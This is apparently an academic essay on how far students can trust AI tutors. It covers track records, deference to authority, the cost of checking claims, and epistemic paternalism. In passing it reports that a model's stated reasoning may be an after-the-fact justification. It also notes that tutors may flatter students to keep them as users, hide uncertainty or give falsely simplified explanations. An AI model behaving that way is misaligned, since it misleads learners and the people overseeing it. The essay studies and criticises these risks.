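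Skill in argument loses the most value as evidence of knowledge when the tutor is an AI. A teacher who handles unexpected objections well probably knows the subject, since few people can improvise a convincing explanation of something they don't understand, but a language model can. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) warns that its fluency creates compelling illusions of comprehension. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tutor gives a smooth explanation with 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. A smooth explanation should then raise a student's confidence from 90% to only about 90.3%. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, add that a model's stated reasoning may be a plausible justification for an answer it had already settled on. The student can still check the explanation step by step, since a valid proof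 is valid wherever it came from, but this requires her to judge the claim itself, which a novice often cannot do.

Agreement between chatbots is also weaker evidence than it looks. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way. They also describe how one system could report a rumour as news and others could then repeat it, so that one false story seems to have many sources. Agreement is better evidence against some errors than others. Two chatbots are unlikely to make the same random slip in a long multiplication, so a matching answer is reassuring. But if many websites repeat the myth that old windows are thicker at the bottom because glass flows, several chatbots could easily repeat it too. Human experts also share textbooks, but some of them have tested this claim by measuring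 the glass.

The nearest equivalent to credentials and the judgement of other experts is a benchmark, a standard set of questions on which developers and researchers score models. A benchmark can be better than a degree in one respect, because testers can ask a model thousands of questions, including every exercise in a particular course, which no school could do with a job applicant. But according to Marchal and colleagues, most factual benchmarks consist of narrow questions with fixed answers. They want experts to test models on complex tasks and agree on a minimum standard for each field before the models are widely used. For a tutor, those tasks should include finding mistakes in students' work, which earlier studies suggest is harder than solving the problems. A score also applies only to the version tested, and a company can replace the model behind a tutor overnight, whereas a teacher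 keeps most of what she learned for her degree.

Interests are easier for a novice to think about. The tutor has no salary or career, so the relevant interests are mostly the vendor's. Marchal and colleagues describe an industry moving towards business models that depend on keeping users, which may conflict with users' long-term interests. A company may gain from telling a student that her essay is excellent, or from giving her the finished answer she wants, but it gains nothing from telling her that the median is 7. So she has more reason to doubt a tutor's praise than its arithmetic. She can't detect a bias that all the companies share by comparing them.

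Of the reasons to trust a teacher, a track record applies best to an AI tutor. A student can give the tutor exercises from the back of a textbook and compare its replies with the printed answers. Thirty correct replies in a row are decent but not overwhelming evidence. A tutor that gets one such question in ten wrong would answer all thirty correctly about 4% of the time, and one that gets one in fifty wrong would do so more than half the time. After 300 correct replies in a row, even a 1% error rate starts to look unlikely, because a tutor with that rate would get them all right only about 5% of the time. Few students will check 300 answers, but a class of thirty could check ten each, provided they all use the same version of the tutor.

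An AI tutor's record of correct answers, like a teacher's, justifies trust only on similar questions. Exercises with printed answers tend to be standard, so a record based on them may not justify trust on unusual questions. When testing the tutor, the student should also include some of her own wrong solutions, because GPT-4's errors in the Munich statistics study clustered in its feedback on wrong answers.

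### Making the tutor easier to check

Marchal and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind or Google Research, ask what an AI system would have to do to deserve trust as a source of knowledge. They judge it by its behaviour, not by whether it really has beliefs or intentions. They want it to be competent, to make claims that others can test, and to behave as an intellectually honest person would.

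A competent system should give correct answers, separate established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, and explain why experts disagree when they do. It should also keep up with new information, for example by revising its account of the Church's positions where necessary when it learns that there is a new pope. To be intellectually honest, it should avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge and change its position when the evidence requires it. Marchal and colleagues report that models still tend to be overconfident and often misjudge what they know.

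Their most useful demand for students is that claims be testable. They call this falsifiability, and it requires a system to show on request what evidence and tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and when its conclusion would no longer hold. A tutor that met this demand might wrongly give the median as 7 but add the counting test that would expose the mistake. The student could then reject the answer without knowing whether the tutor is generally reliable.

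A model's account of how it reached an answer may be inaccurate, and current methods for examining its internal workings may not scale to the largest systems. Long explanations also take effort to read. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people either ignored complex explanations or trusted the system more just because it had given one. A condition the student can test herself avoids much of this difficulty, since it works even if the tutor's account of its reasoning is false.

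### Trust that stops asking questions

Most accounts of trust concern what one person believes about another, but Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a kind that people can also have towards objects. A climber trusts a rope in this sense when they rely on it and put its reliability out of mind. People can trust the ground in the same way. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but doesn't trust it, because they keep looking where they put their feet.

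Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they cannot question everything at once. It lets them treat outside things almost as parts of themselves, which is why someone can feel betrayed by a broken ladder much as they might by their own memory. This trust is a general disposition, so it comes in degrees and allows an occasional question. It also involves more than trust in the manufacturer. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, and can't learn that from the maker's good intentions. Nguyen adds that some machine-learning systems have developed beyond their makers' ability to understand them.

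On this account, a student can rely on an AI tutor without trusting it, by using its explanation to get started and still checking the result. If she comes to trust the tutor, she stops checking, and this is more natural the better the tutor has been. Sometimes it is also reasonable. A student learning calculus may have to trust the tutor's arithmetic in order to get to the calculus.

A walker who steps in a hole finds out immediately, but a student who believes a false explanation may feel that she has understood something and not discover the mistake until an exam, if at all. Bad experiences therefore teach people when to stop trusting the ground much more dependably than when to stop trusting a tutor. A student who has stopped questioning what her tutor says depends on someone else to question it.

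### Who can check for the student

Tanchuk and Taylor argue in *Personalized Learning with AI Tutors* (2025) that responsibility for trust should be shared and includes a duty to work together to improve the conditions in which people learn. They propose five knowledge-related criteria for judging people, tools and institutions: motivation, inclusivity, accountability, accuracy and reciprocal transparency.

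A school choosing a mathematics tutor could turn these criteria into practical questions:

- **Motivation:** Does the vendor do better when pupils learn more, or when they spend longer on the product?
- **Inclusivity:** Does the tutor work as well for pupils who write in a second language or learned a different method of long division?
- **Accountability:** Who corrects an error, and who tells the pupils who have already seen it?
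- **Accuracy:** How often is the tutor right on this syllabus and with pupils of this age?
- **Reciprocal transparency:** Can pupils find out how the tutor works, and do they know what it records about them?

A tutor that was always right would deserve belief whatever its vendor's motives, but students cannot observe accuracy directly. They therefore have reason to consider the vendor's motives and its willingness to correct mistakes, which are partly evidence of accuracy and partly what keeps a tutor accurate after the next update.

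Sharing responsibility partly answers Flenady and Sparrow's complaint, because the student is no longer the only one who has to answer for the tutor. But everyone may assume someone else is checking. Freiman discusses this as the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that nobody can say who is to blame for it. If a tutor teaches a class the wrong way to find a median, the fault could lie with the company that trained the model, the company that built the tutor on it, the school that bought it or the teacher who assigned it. A school can reduce the problem by making one person responsible for receiving error reports and acting on them.

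Teachers are well placed to do some of the checking because they know the subject and the mistakes their pupils usually make. Standley's principle that teachers should take more care when pupils are less able to judge for themselves plausibly extends to the tools they assign. Suppose a tutor sends a school's pupils 10,000 messages in a month, and a teacher reads 200 of them at random and finds six errors. She can tell her class that about 3% of the messages are probably wrong, which justifies some confidence in the messages overall, and she may notice that most of the errors concern fractions. But she can't say which of the 9,800 messages she didn't read are wrong, so a pupil who needs to be sure of a particular answer still has to check it.

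Having a person read every message before it goes out, as human tutors did in the Eedi trial, would solve this but give up much of the saving in staff time. Limiting the tutor's sources takes less work. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025) describes NeuroBot TA, an AI teaching assistant that 190 medical students used in a neuroscience course, and suggests that students may trust a chatbot more if it draws only on curated expert sources. They have some reason to, since someone who knows the subject chose the material. But the chatbot can still misstate what a good textbook says, and nobody approves its answers before students read them. The extra trust is justified only to the extent that curation reduces errors.

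A school's approval is also worth less if the school did no testing of its own. Goldman gives little weight to an expert who merely repeats another. For the same reason, if a school picked a tutor because the vendor advertised a high benchmark score, its recommendation adds almost nothing to the advertisement. Independent evaluators can do better because they have time to run thousands of conversations and can repeat the tests when the model changes. Marchal and colleagues also want developers to log significant updates publicly and retract outputs that prove false. A school could use such a log to tell when its own test results are out of date.

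Even good institutional checking may depend on keeping human teachers involved. Flenady and Sparrow argue that students come to care about a discipline's standards through people who hold them to those standards and expect to be questioned in return. They fear that students who write mainly for machines will lack both the skill and the motivation to hold AI output to those standards. Their prediction concerns tutors that largely replace teachers, and it has less force where a teacher still reads students' work and argues with them about it.

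## Why check a tutor that is usually right?

Suppose a student knows, perhaps from her school's tests, that her AI tutor is right far more often than she is. Checking its claims takes time, and she may do it badly. Some philosophers would advise her to set her own opinion aside whenever the tutor gives one.

### The case for not checking

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that believing on authority is compatible with thinking for yourself, and even follows from it. By an authority she means, roughly, someone better placed than you to find the truth about a subject. According to her preemption thesis, an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces your other reasons rather than adding to them. You don't forget the other reasons, but you stop using them to decide. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) repeats Zagzebski's example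 of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing her hurry against the price of a ticket. A review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that she allows an object to be an authority, so the thesis could cover an AI tutor.

Her main argument comes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a tutor answers 95 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and a student answers 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 41 questions, and the tutor will be right on 38 of those. If the student always follows the tutor, she gets 95 right. If she sides with herself in a quarter of the disagreements, without being able to tell which ones she has right, her score falls to about 86, so giving her own opinion some weight makes her less accurate.

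Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments on predicting which of two lights will flash. When the green light flashes 75% of the time, people tend to predict green 75% of the time, which makes them right on only about 62.5% of trials. Rats choose green every time and are right on 75%.

The argument is especially strong for novices, because their misconceptions affect how they weigh the evidence. A student who is convinced that heavy objects fall faster will treat that belief as evidence against a tutor who says otherwise.

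### Noticing when an authority is badly wrong

Lackey objects that someone who defers completely has no way to recognise an authority's gross errors. Zagzebski gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She replies that the patient can be more certain that this is too many pills than that the doctor is a good guide, and so can stop treating the doctor as an authority. But Lackey points out that the advice seems absurd only because of what else the patient knows, which preemption requires her to set aside. If she may drop an authority whenever its advice clashes badly enough with her other evidence, she is still weighing evidence.

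Lackey also denies that the argument from accuracy requires anyone to replace their own reasons. A student could keep her reasons but always give the tutor's word more weight, and she would be just as accurate. She could do even better by following the tutor except when its claim is highly doubtful. In the example above, the student is right and the tutor wrong on about three questions. If she recognises two of them and overrules the tutor only there, she scores 97.

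This depends on the student's doubts being good ones, and novices find many true claims outrageous. A student may be certain that 0.999... is less than 1, though the two are equal. *Preemptive Authority* defends the preemption thesis on the ground that a layperson can find an expert's judgement outrageous without having good reason to reject it. According to Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Thomas Grundmann thinks laypeople can instead rely on evidence from outside the subject, such as a logical mistake or another authority's disagreement. This is useful advice for novices, but a tutor that gives the median of 2, 9, 5 and 4 as 7 has made no obvious logical mistake, and a student who asks nobody else won't hear any disagreement.

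Constantin and Grundmann offer another defence, which Jäger also discusses. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, a layperson can look at the clear sky and see that it isn't. They say the question is then no longer within the astronomer's area of authority, because the layperson can answer it equally well. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would apparently lose her authority even if the comet appeared as predicted. Both sides allow the student to trust her own test when it is good enough, and she can count the values below 7 at least as reliably as the tutor can.

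Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, more like personal trainers than oracles, and weigh their word with all the other evidence. She argues that even a complete novice, such as Hardwig's layperson who cannot judge an expert's evidence, can weigh evidence about the expert's reliability, and that the result may be almost total deference. A student who keeps her own reasons is also protected if she later has to give up the tutor. Lackey warns that someone who has relied on one authority for years may have gathered very little evidence of her own.

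### Understanding as an aim of education

Jäger's own objection is that preemption ignores the understanding a good authority can offer. He describes understanding as a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, including how strongly different reasons count for or against a claim. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and contrasts it with "Socratic" authority, which helps people improve their own reasoning and may not give them answers at all.

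One of Jäger's examples comes from the philosopher Bocheński, who trained as a pilot. Bocheński carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Jäger uses the story to show that an authority may not have considered the learner's reasons. Bocheński was probably wise to follow the instructor, but he could not learn from the order alone what was wrong with his plan.

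A student who has answered 7 and simply replaces it with the tutor's 4.5 is in a similar position. She now has the right answer but may not know that she should have sorted the list, so she will probably get the next problem like it wrong. Jäger says schoolteachers typically want pupils to see where and why they went wrong, rather than abandon their reasons. He still accepts that preemption may be appropriate when someone has no idea about a question and the authority is known to be highly reliable.

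In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) asks whether a chatbot can help people understand. She assumes that understanding depends on how well a person's beliefs fit together. If understanding only meant knowing a correct explanation, she says, an accurate chatbot could obviously provide it. In her view, a good teacher needs "epistemic empathy", the ability to see a subject from the student's position, and "epistemic care", a concern for the student's intellectual good that leads the teacher to act.

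Malfatti told ChatGPT 4.0 that she had seen wild flamingos at Lake Constance and found it weird. Without being asked, it offered three explanations: the birds had strayed while migrating, escaped from captivity or been released on purpose. It also suggested contacting wildlife authorities or nearby zoos, which would be an independent check. When she then said that she believed the Earth was flat and wanted help convincing her friends, it listed flat-Earth arguments but stressed that the scientific evidence was against them. Malfatti concludes that ChatGPT can behave like a caring teacher but cannot care, because it lacks the right motives.

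She gave a few prompts to a model that is now old and judged the replies herself. Her tests show that a chatbot can respond sensibly to a puzzled user, but not that anyone understood more afterwards. She thinks motives matter partly because a teacher who cares will help students more dependably. Researchers could test how dependably a tutor helps students without deciding whether it cares.

Malfatti also imagines "ChatGPT 95", a future version that uses only the best available information and admits when it has no answer. She has no doubt that its users could gain knowledge by believing it, but she treats whether they would gain understanding as a separate question. So even a student with a nearly perfect tutor may have a reason to test what it says. For example, counting the values on either side of a proposed median helps the student connect the number to what a median is for. Using a spreadsheet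 would also catch a wrong median, but the student would learn much less from it.

### What a check is worth

A student still has to decide which claims are worth checking. Let p be the chance that a claim is false, h the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss from believing the falsehood, and c the time and effort a check takes, in the same units as L. If catching an error avoids the whole loss, and checks never raise false alarms, a check is worthwhile on average when p × h × L is greater than c.

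Herklotz and colleagues found an error rate of 0.07 in GPT-4's feedback on a statistics exam. With p = 0.07, a student who catches 15% of errors, about the rate at which learners reported a chatbot's errors in one experiment, gains 0.07 × 0.15 × L, or 0.0105L, from each check. A student who catches 60% gains 0.042L, four times as much. If a false belief leads to an hour of later confusion, a check saves the weaker student about 38 seconds on average and the stronger one about two and a half minutes. A check that takes a minute therefore saves time overall only for the stronger student.

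Poor checkers therefore have less reason to check, and so get less practice. But this calculation ignores the value of practice because it treats each check in isolation. If practice raised the weaker student's h to 0.60, each later one-minute check would save her a net minute and a half or so. Over 200 checks she would save roughly five hours, so the practice would be worthwhile if it took less time than that. Whether she could realistically improve that much depends on how well people can learn to check.

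Even a student who is weak at checking can benefit by using quick checks on suspicious claims. A counting test that takes five seconds is well worth doing if its benefit is worth 38 seconds of her time. Because GPT-4's errors on the statistics exam clustered in its feedback on wrong answers, a student probably gains far more from checking what the tutor says about her mistakes than from checking its other feedback.

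False alarms can make checking harmful. Suppose the stronger student also rejects 5% of true claims, and that rejecting a truth does as much harm as believing a falsehood. With 93% of the claims true, false alarms add an expected loss of 0.93 × 0.05 × L, or 0.0465L, per check. That is more than the 0.042L she gains by catching errors, so she would do better not to check even if checking took no time. She can avoid much of this loss by looking again when a check fails, before concluding that the tutor is wrong.

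Small risks add up over a course. If 50 claims are independent and each is 2% likely to be false, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one is false is about 64%. A student could reasonably believe each claim in her notes and also believe that the notes contain a mistake. Each claim is still only 2% likely to be false, so it makes more sense to check the ones that later lessons build on, where a mistake would do more harm, than to check all 50.

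Real errors may not be independent. If the 50 claims came in five blocks of ten, and each block had a 2% chance of being entirely wrong, the chance of any error would fall to just under 10%. But if an error did occur, the student would have at least ten false beliefs, probably all from the same misunderstanding.

### When a whole class uses one tutor

Suppose thirty students learn a claim from thirty separate sources, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. Most likely, at most one student will end up with a false belief, which the others can correct. If all thirty get the same answer from one tutor, the average number of false beliefs is unchanged, but there is a 2% chance that the whole class is wrong, and comparing notes would not reveal the mistake.

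When a whole class receives the same error, a student who finds it and tells the other 29 may prevent thirty losses, so even the weaker checker's effort is worth up to 0.315L instead of 0.0105L. If each student had an independent 15% chance of catching the error, at least one would catch it more than 99% of the time. The real chance is lower, because classmates often have the same knowledge gaps and may leave the checking to each other. A teacher could reduce the second problem by assigning each student a few claims to check and report on.

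AI tutors are not the only source of shared errors, since textbooks also spread the same mistakes to every reader. Two students who compare a chatbot's answers may notice its random mistakes, but not a misconception that it repeats to nearly everyone who asks.

### When errors are rare

As tutors improve, students have less reason to check and fewer errors to practise on. If 2% of claims are false and a student catches 15% of the errors, she will find, on average, one error for every 333 claims she checks, and could easily conclude that checking is pointless. Lange (2025) warns in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that a record of success can make an AI system seem infallible, so that users assume it has already considered their reasons.

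A student can be better off with a more accurate tutor even if she stops checking its claims. Suppose a tutor is wrong 7% of the time (p = 0.07) and a student who checks every claim catches 60% of the errors (h = 0.60). She still wrongly believes about 2.8% of its claims. With a tutor that is wrong only 2% of the time, she could believe everything and do slightly better.

The error rate may rise again, perhaps after an update or when she moves on to harder topics. If p went back to 0.07 after her h had fallen to 0.15, she would wrongly believe about 6% of the claims, twice as many as before. Lange similarly worries that experts who always defer to AI will lose the ability to challenge it when it fails. How much this matters for students depends on whether their skill fades and whether a teacher or tester would notice the tutor getting worse.

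### Being able to justify a belief

A student might also want to be able to defend her beliefs, even if checking never changes them. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer based only on the word of a competent colleague. The oncologist knows the diagnosis but has not seen the test results and cannot answer questions about them. Lackey thinks the oncologist should not state the diagnosis flatly to the patient, because experts need to be able to respond to challenges. Many students are preparing for jobs in which people will ask them for reasons.

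The example shows that justification is useful to people who depend on experts, not that it is valuable in itself. Zagzebski could also say that a student with good evidence of her tutor's accuracy is already justified in believing what the tutor says. But "the tutor is nearly always right" supports all the tutor's claims equally well, and doesn't help the student explain why the median is 4.5 and not 7. Siegel would value the ability to give such explanations for its own sake. His view is hard to prove to someone who cares only about true belief, but his reason for checking would apply even if the tutor never made a mistake.

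### Where deference is the better policy

Lange rejects preemption but still recommends deferring to a reliable AI system by default. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant evidence that the system may not have considered.

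A student can often recognise these situations even if she cannot judge the claim itself. For example, she may know that her lecturer counts zero as a natural number, while the tutor has assumed that the natural numbers start at one.

Lange thinks that few current systems easily qualify for this kind of deference. The rule would also let many ordinary errors through, because a tutor can give a wrong median without showing any of the four warning signs. A student could catch some of these errors by checking a few random claims each week, along with those her later work depends on.

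For most other claims, learners are often better off trusting the tutor. A history student who wants the boiling point of ethanol to settle an argument can take the tutor's word, since she loses little if it is wrong. A beginner may also do better to accept a reliable tutor's account of a new topic and test it once she knows enough. If a mistake could be serious and a learner would probably miss it, she should ask someone who is better at checking. For example, a chemistry student who isn't sure whether two substances are safe to mix should ask her teacher first.

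## May a tutor withhold things for the student's own good?

A student asks a hint-only tutor for the median of 2, 9, 5 and 4, and it replies with a question about sorting the list instead of the answer, 4.5. Its makers withhold the answer because they expect her to learn more by working it out, and they probably never asked whether she agreed. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they know or believe. A tutor can also interfere in ways the student is less likely to notice, by hiding its uncertainty, simplifying to the point of falsehood, limiting her sources or personalising what it shows her.

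### What counts as epistemic paternalism

Goldman introduced the idea in 1991 with the example of a judge who keeps evidence from a jury. The judge may exclude hearsay or a defendant's past crimes, because jurors tend to give such evidence too much weight and could reach the wrong verdict. More evidence usually helps people find the truth, but Goldman argued that people who can easily share all the relevant evidence don't always have to, in schools as well as courts. Health classes, for example, don't give drug dealers equal time to argue that drugs are safe.

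Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the practice at length in a 2013 book. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, sets out his three conditions for calling something epistemically paternalistic:

- **Interference:** It limits someone's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit.
- **No consultation:** Whoever interferes does not ask the person about it.
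- **Intended improvement:** The purpose is to leave the person better off in what they know or believe.

The last condition concerns the purpose, so a tutor that withholds answers and teaches nobody anything can still meet it.

Leaving something out is not always interference. Hrishikesh Joshi (2025) points out that anyone explaining something has to select and summarise. He suggests that experts avoid paternalism if they give a representative summary and keep the rest of the evidence accessible. He admits there are grey areas, such as an important finding that appears only in footnote 38. By this test, a tutor that skips a proof but will show it on request is not being paternalistic.

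Jackson, in *What’s Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, would define epistemic paternalism by a lack of consent rather than a lack of consultation. If a tutor asks a student whether she wants only hints, and gives her only hints after she says no, it has consulted her but acted without her consent. Jackson also asks how much interference is enough to count as paternalism, since a talkative neighbour and a brainwasher both affect what people learn. A hint-only tutor hardly interferes with a student who can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab, but it interferes much more with a pupil in a supervised classroom.

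Another difficulty is that people who withhold information often have mixed motives. A judge who excludes evidence mainly wants to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and cares about jurors' beliefs as a means to that end. Jackson argues that if epistemic paternalism must aim only at someone's knowledge, it almost never happens, but if mixed motives count, it is hard to say how it differs from ordinary paternalism. The makers of AI tutors probably have mixed motives too. A company might give hints instead of answers partly because schools won't buy a product that does pupils' homework. The hints could still be good for pupils, but the company's decision to use them would be weaker evidence of that.

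### Whether anyone has the authority to interfere

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes two tests for whether an interference is justified. The burden-of-proof test requires evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to be better off than under the alternatives. The alignment test requires that other considerations, such as fairness or wellbeing, either support the interference or don't count against it.

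A trial in which a hint-only tutor raised a class's average score would not be enough to meet the first test, because some pupils might have learned more from worked answers. Hints also don't help pupils who stop using the tutor, and many largely stopped in the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo. Croce would accept good reasons to think a particular learner will benefit, which is closer to how teachers decide.

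In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock argues that interference with a competent adult can never pass the alignment test. Adults have what she calls personal sovereignty, a claim to decide whether others interfere with them, so there is always a reason against interfering. The paternalist therefore has to show that the gain in knowledge outweighs this reason, and Bullock asks where that much value could come from.

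Epistemic paternalism, or interfering with people's inquiry to improve what they know, might be justified because knowledge makes people's lives go better. But then it is a form of ordinary paternalism, and the same reasoning would sometimes justify keeping people ignorant. Bullock cites research suggesting that an inflated view of oneself can protect against depression, so a tutor designed on this principle might tell a weak student that her essays are excellent. The other possible justification is that knowledge is valuable apart from wellbeing. Bullock doubts that this value is large enough to justify the interference. She imagines someone who plays you physics lectures while you sleep so that you will learn quantum mechanics, a subject that doesn't interest you and won't affect your life. She thinks you could rightly complain, even if you had wanted to learn the subject.

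Unlike the sleeper, a student who has enrolled in a physics course has chosen the goal, if not every method of reaching it. Croce also mentions a reply from Pritchard, who suggests that a small loss of autonomy now may be justified if it gives the person more autonomy later. This is a good defence of withholding an answer for ten minutes so that a student learns to find such answers herself, but a poor one of hiding something from her permanently.

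### Who knows enough to interfere

Goldman thought that only experts could justifiably interfere with someone's inquiry. Croce disagrees, and gives the example of Joseph, a young mathematician working through a famous, already solved problem because he wants to understand it. His supervisor, a leading expert, stops at his desk and tells him the solution before he can speak. She means to help, but she spoils his attempt. An ordinary chatbot does something similar when a student asks whether her first step is right and it replies with the whole solution. Disclosing an answer can therefore interfere with someone's inquiry as much as withholding it.

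Croce concludes that a justified paternalist must be sensitive to what learners need and can use, and able to weigh the benefits against other considerations. Experts may lack these abilities, but he thinks institutions can have them if the people who design their procedures have them and the procedures reflect them. Treating an AI tutor like an institution is probably the best way to apply his view, since it avoids asking whether software can be sensitive. For instance, designers who understood learners would not write a rule that withholds the answer from a pupil who has already tried six times.

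Joshi thinks the paternalist needs to know even more. In his main example, Mustard correctly believes that Wadsworth murdered Green. He wants Peacock to believe it too, but he fears that she is prejudiced against Scarlett, so he doesn't mention that someone saw Scarlett leaving the mansion that evening. Peacock reaches the right conclusion about the murder. However, she knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has heavy gambling debts, and Mustard doesn't. If he had told her about the sighting, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud.

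Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover, by analogy with the pollution a factory causes while making something useful. To avoid spillovers, the paternalist must understand the subject, any other subjects the evidence bears on, and the person's total evidence. In a science lesson, a tutor might similarly drop one odd reading from a set of temperatures so that a pupil can see the trend. If the pupil had set up the thermometer herself, she might have realized from that reading that someone had moved it into the sun.

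Hiding a fact could also have beneficial spillovers, since the fact might have misled the person about something else. Joshi replies that people are usually good at seeing what evidence supports, so hiding it tends to do more harm than good. That seems right about everyday matters, such as inferring rain from wet streets, but it is less convincing about novices in subjects full of common misconceptions. Joshi accepts that a primary school mathematics teacher may sometimes interfere, because she knows far more than her pupils and the spillovers are likely to be small.

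An AI tutor can model each student from her answers, her mistakes and estimates of which skills she has mastered. For an exercise on medians, this may come close to meeting Joshi's demand, because the tutor has seen most of the relevant evidence. In history or biology, the model is likely to miss a great deal, such as what the student heard from her grandmother or read last summer. Pieces of evidence also matter in combination. The seven facts in Joshi's story form 21 pairs, while a hundred facts form 4,950, and Peacock needed at least three facts together to suspect Scarlett. A tutor that collected much more about a student's life would know her evidence better, but it would seriously reduce her privacy.

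How much the tutor needs to know also depends on how long it withholds something. Joshi worries less about juries partly because jurors can presumably look into whatever they like after the trial. Similarly, withholding an answer for ten minutes is unlikely to do lasting damage to a student's other beliefs.

The tutor can also ask the learner what she is trying to find out. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that people usually help a learner better when they consult her, because her interests change as she learns. He imagines someone in a library who hides an unreliable book about the Vietnam War from a novice. This may spare her some errors, but the book might have been a good introduction to a related topic that would have fascinated her. An AI tutor can easily keep asking every learner about her aims, which a teacher with thirty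 pupils can't do, so its makers have less excuse for not consulting learners.

### True beliefs without better judgement

Even a well-informed paternalist may improve what a student believes without improving how she thinks. Fratantonio's *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* describes Jenny, who believes whatever she reads, whether in a history book or a fantasy novel. Her parents remove every book from the house except the history books. Jenny reads in one of them that the Second World War ended in 1945, and believes it.

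Fratantonio thinks it plausible that Jenny now knows this. If her parents had left one fantasy book on the shelf, many philosophers would say that she didn't know it, because she could easily have picked up that book and believed something false. With only history books available, her belief is true, has good support and could not easily have been wrong. But Jenny is still as gullible as before, and will believe in unicorns the next time she finds a fantasy novel. She would do well in a history exam, so a school could easily miss the problem. Fratantonio suggests that teaching knowledge and teaching good judgement may require different methods.

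She is more hopeful about nudges, which influence people's choices without removing any options, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. The philosopher Daniella Meehan objects that nudges only mask intellectual faults, much as bubble wrap protects a vase without making it less fragile. Meehan also thinks nudges make people mentally lazy. Fratantonio replies that if nudges can make people lazy, they can change lasting habits of mind, so they might also improve those habits.

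Nudges that make people stop and think seem the most promising to Fratantonio. One well-known example is a picture of a fly in a urinal, which gets users to pay attention to their aim. A tutor could place a question such as "How could you tell if this were wrong?" beside its answers. But Fratantonio offers no evidence that such prompts make students more careful thinkers, and says the question is partly empirical. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) mentions an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work at all after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.

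### Withholding an answer and withholding a check

Suppose one tutor won't tell a student that the median is 4.5 but teaches her to check a median by counting the values above and below it. Another tutor gives her the answer but won't explain what a median is or show its working. With the first tutor, she learns to check any median she finds, as well as any the tutor later gives her. With the second, she has a correct answer that she can only take on trust. If tutors withhold things so that students learn to think for themselves, that aim supports withholding the answer and counts against withholding the explanation.

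The distinction is useful but not sharp, because an answer can itself be a means of checking. A student who has worked out 7 may discover her mistake only when she sees 4.5 printed at the back of the book. She needs to see the answer at some point, but only after she has tried the problem, so it is sensible that the redesigned Khanmigo shares more only after a wrong attempt. What a student needs for a check also depends on what she already knows. For example, a definition of the median won't help a pupil who doesn't understand it.

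Withholding an answer is therefore fairly easy to defend if the student can still test her own work and can eventually get the answer. The other practices are harder to defend because they more often affect her ability to check.

**Hiding uncertainty** keeps a student from knowing which claims most need checking. Suppose a tutor makes 100 claims, of which 80 are each 98% likely to be true and 20 are each 70% likely. On average, about 7.6 of the claims will be false, and 6 of those will be among the doubtful 20. If the student has time to check 20 claims and catches every error in them, she will find about 6 errors when she knows which claims are doubtful, but only about 1.5 when she picks at random. The tutor could mark only the doubtful claims, since constant warnings might confuse a beginner. The marks would help only if they were accurate and the student acted on them.

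**Simplifying falsely** has some respectable defenders. Bullock mentions "lies-to-children", such as teaching that Newton's mechanics gives a complete account of motion so that students will find quantum mechanics easier later. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that telling pupils all drugs are bad might leave them with fewer false beliefs than an accurate but heavily qualified account. Simpson suspects that such teaching has often left pupils with more false beliefs, by presenting marijuana as dangerous and alcohol and prescription painkillers as safe. He offers no data, and agrees with Ahlstrom-Vij that the question is empirical. If he is right, this is a clear example of a spillover.

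False simplifications can also make good checks seem to fail. If a tutor tells a pupil that nobody can take 5 from 3, and she tries it on a calculator, she will see −2. Her check worked, but she may conclude that the calculator is broken or that she pressed the wrong key. The tutor could have told her that the subtraction has no answer among the numbers she has learned so far, which is true and hardly any longer. Similarly, a physics tutor can say that Newton's laws are extremely accurate for objects of everyday size and speed. When a few extra words make a simplification true, there is little reason to teach the false version.

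**Limiting sources** does little harm when a tutor answers only from the course textbook and tells students so, because they can still look elsewhere. It does more harm when the tutor also decides which sources students see. They then face Jenny's problem, because they get no practice telling good sources from bad. Their checks are also less independent than they seem, since a book the tutor chose may share the tutor's mistakes.

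Joshi recommends a gentler method, taken from the philosopher Endre Begby, in which an expert warns people about misleading evidence instead of hiding it. A tutor could mention the myth that glass flows in old windows, then explain why experts reject it. Students who come across the claim later will already know the reply. If the tutor is wrong, this method could lead students to dismiss a correct objection, so the tutor should also tell them where to find the evidence.

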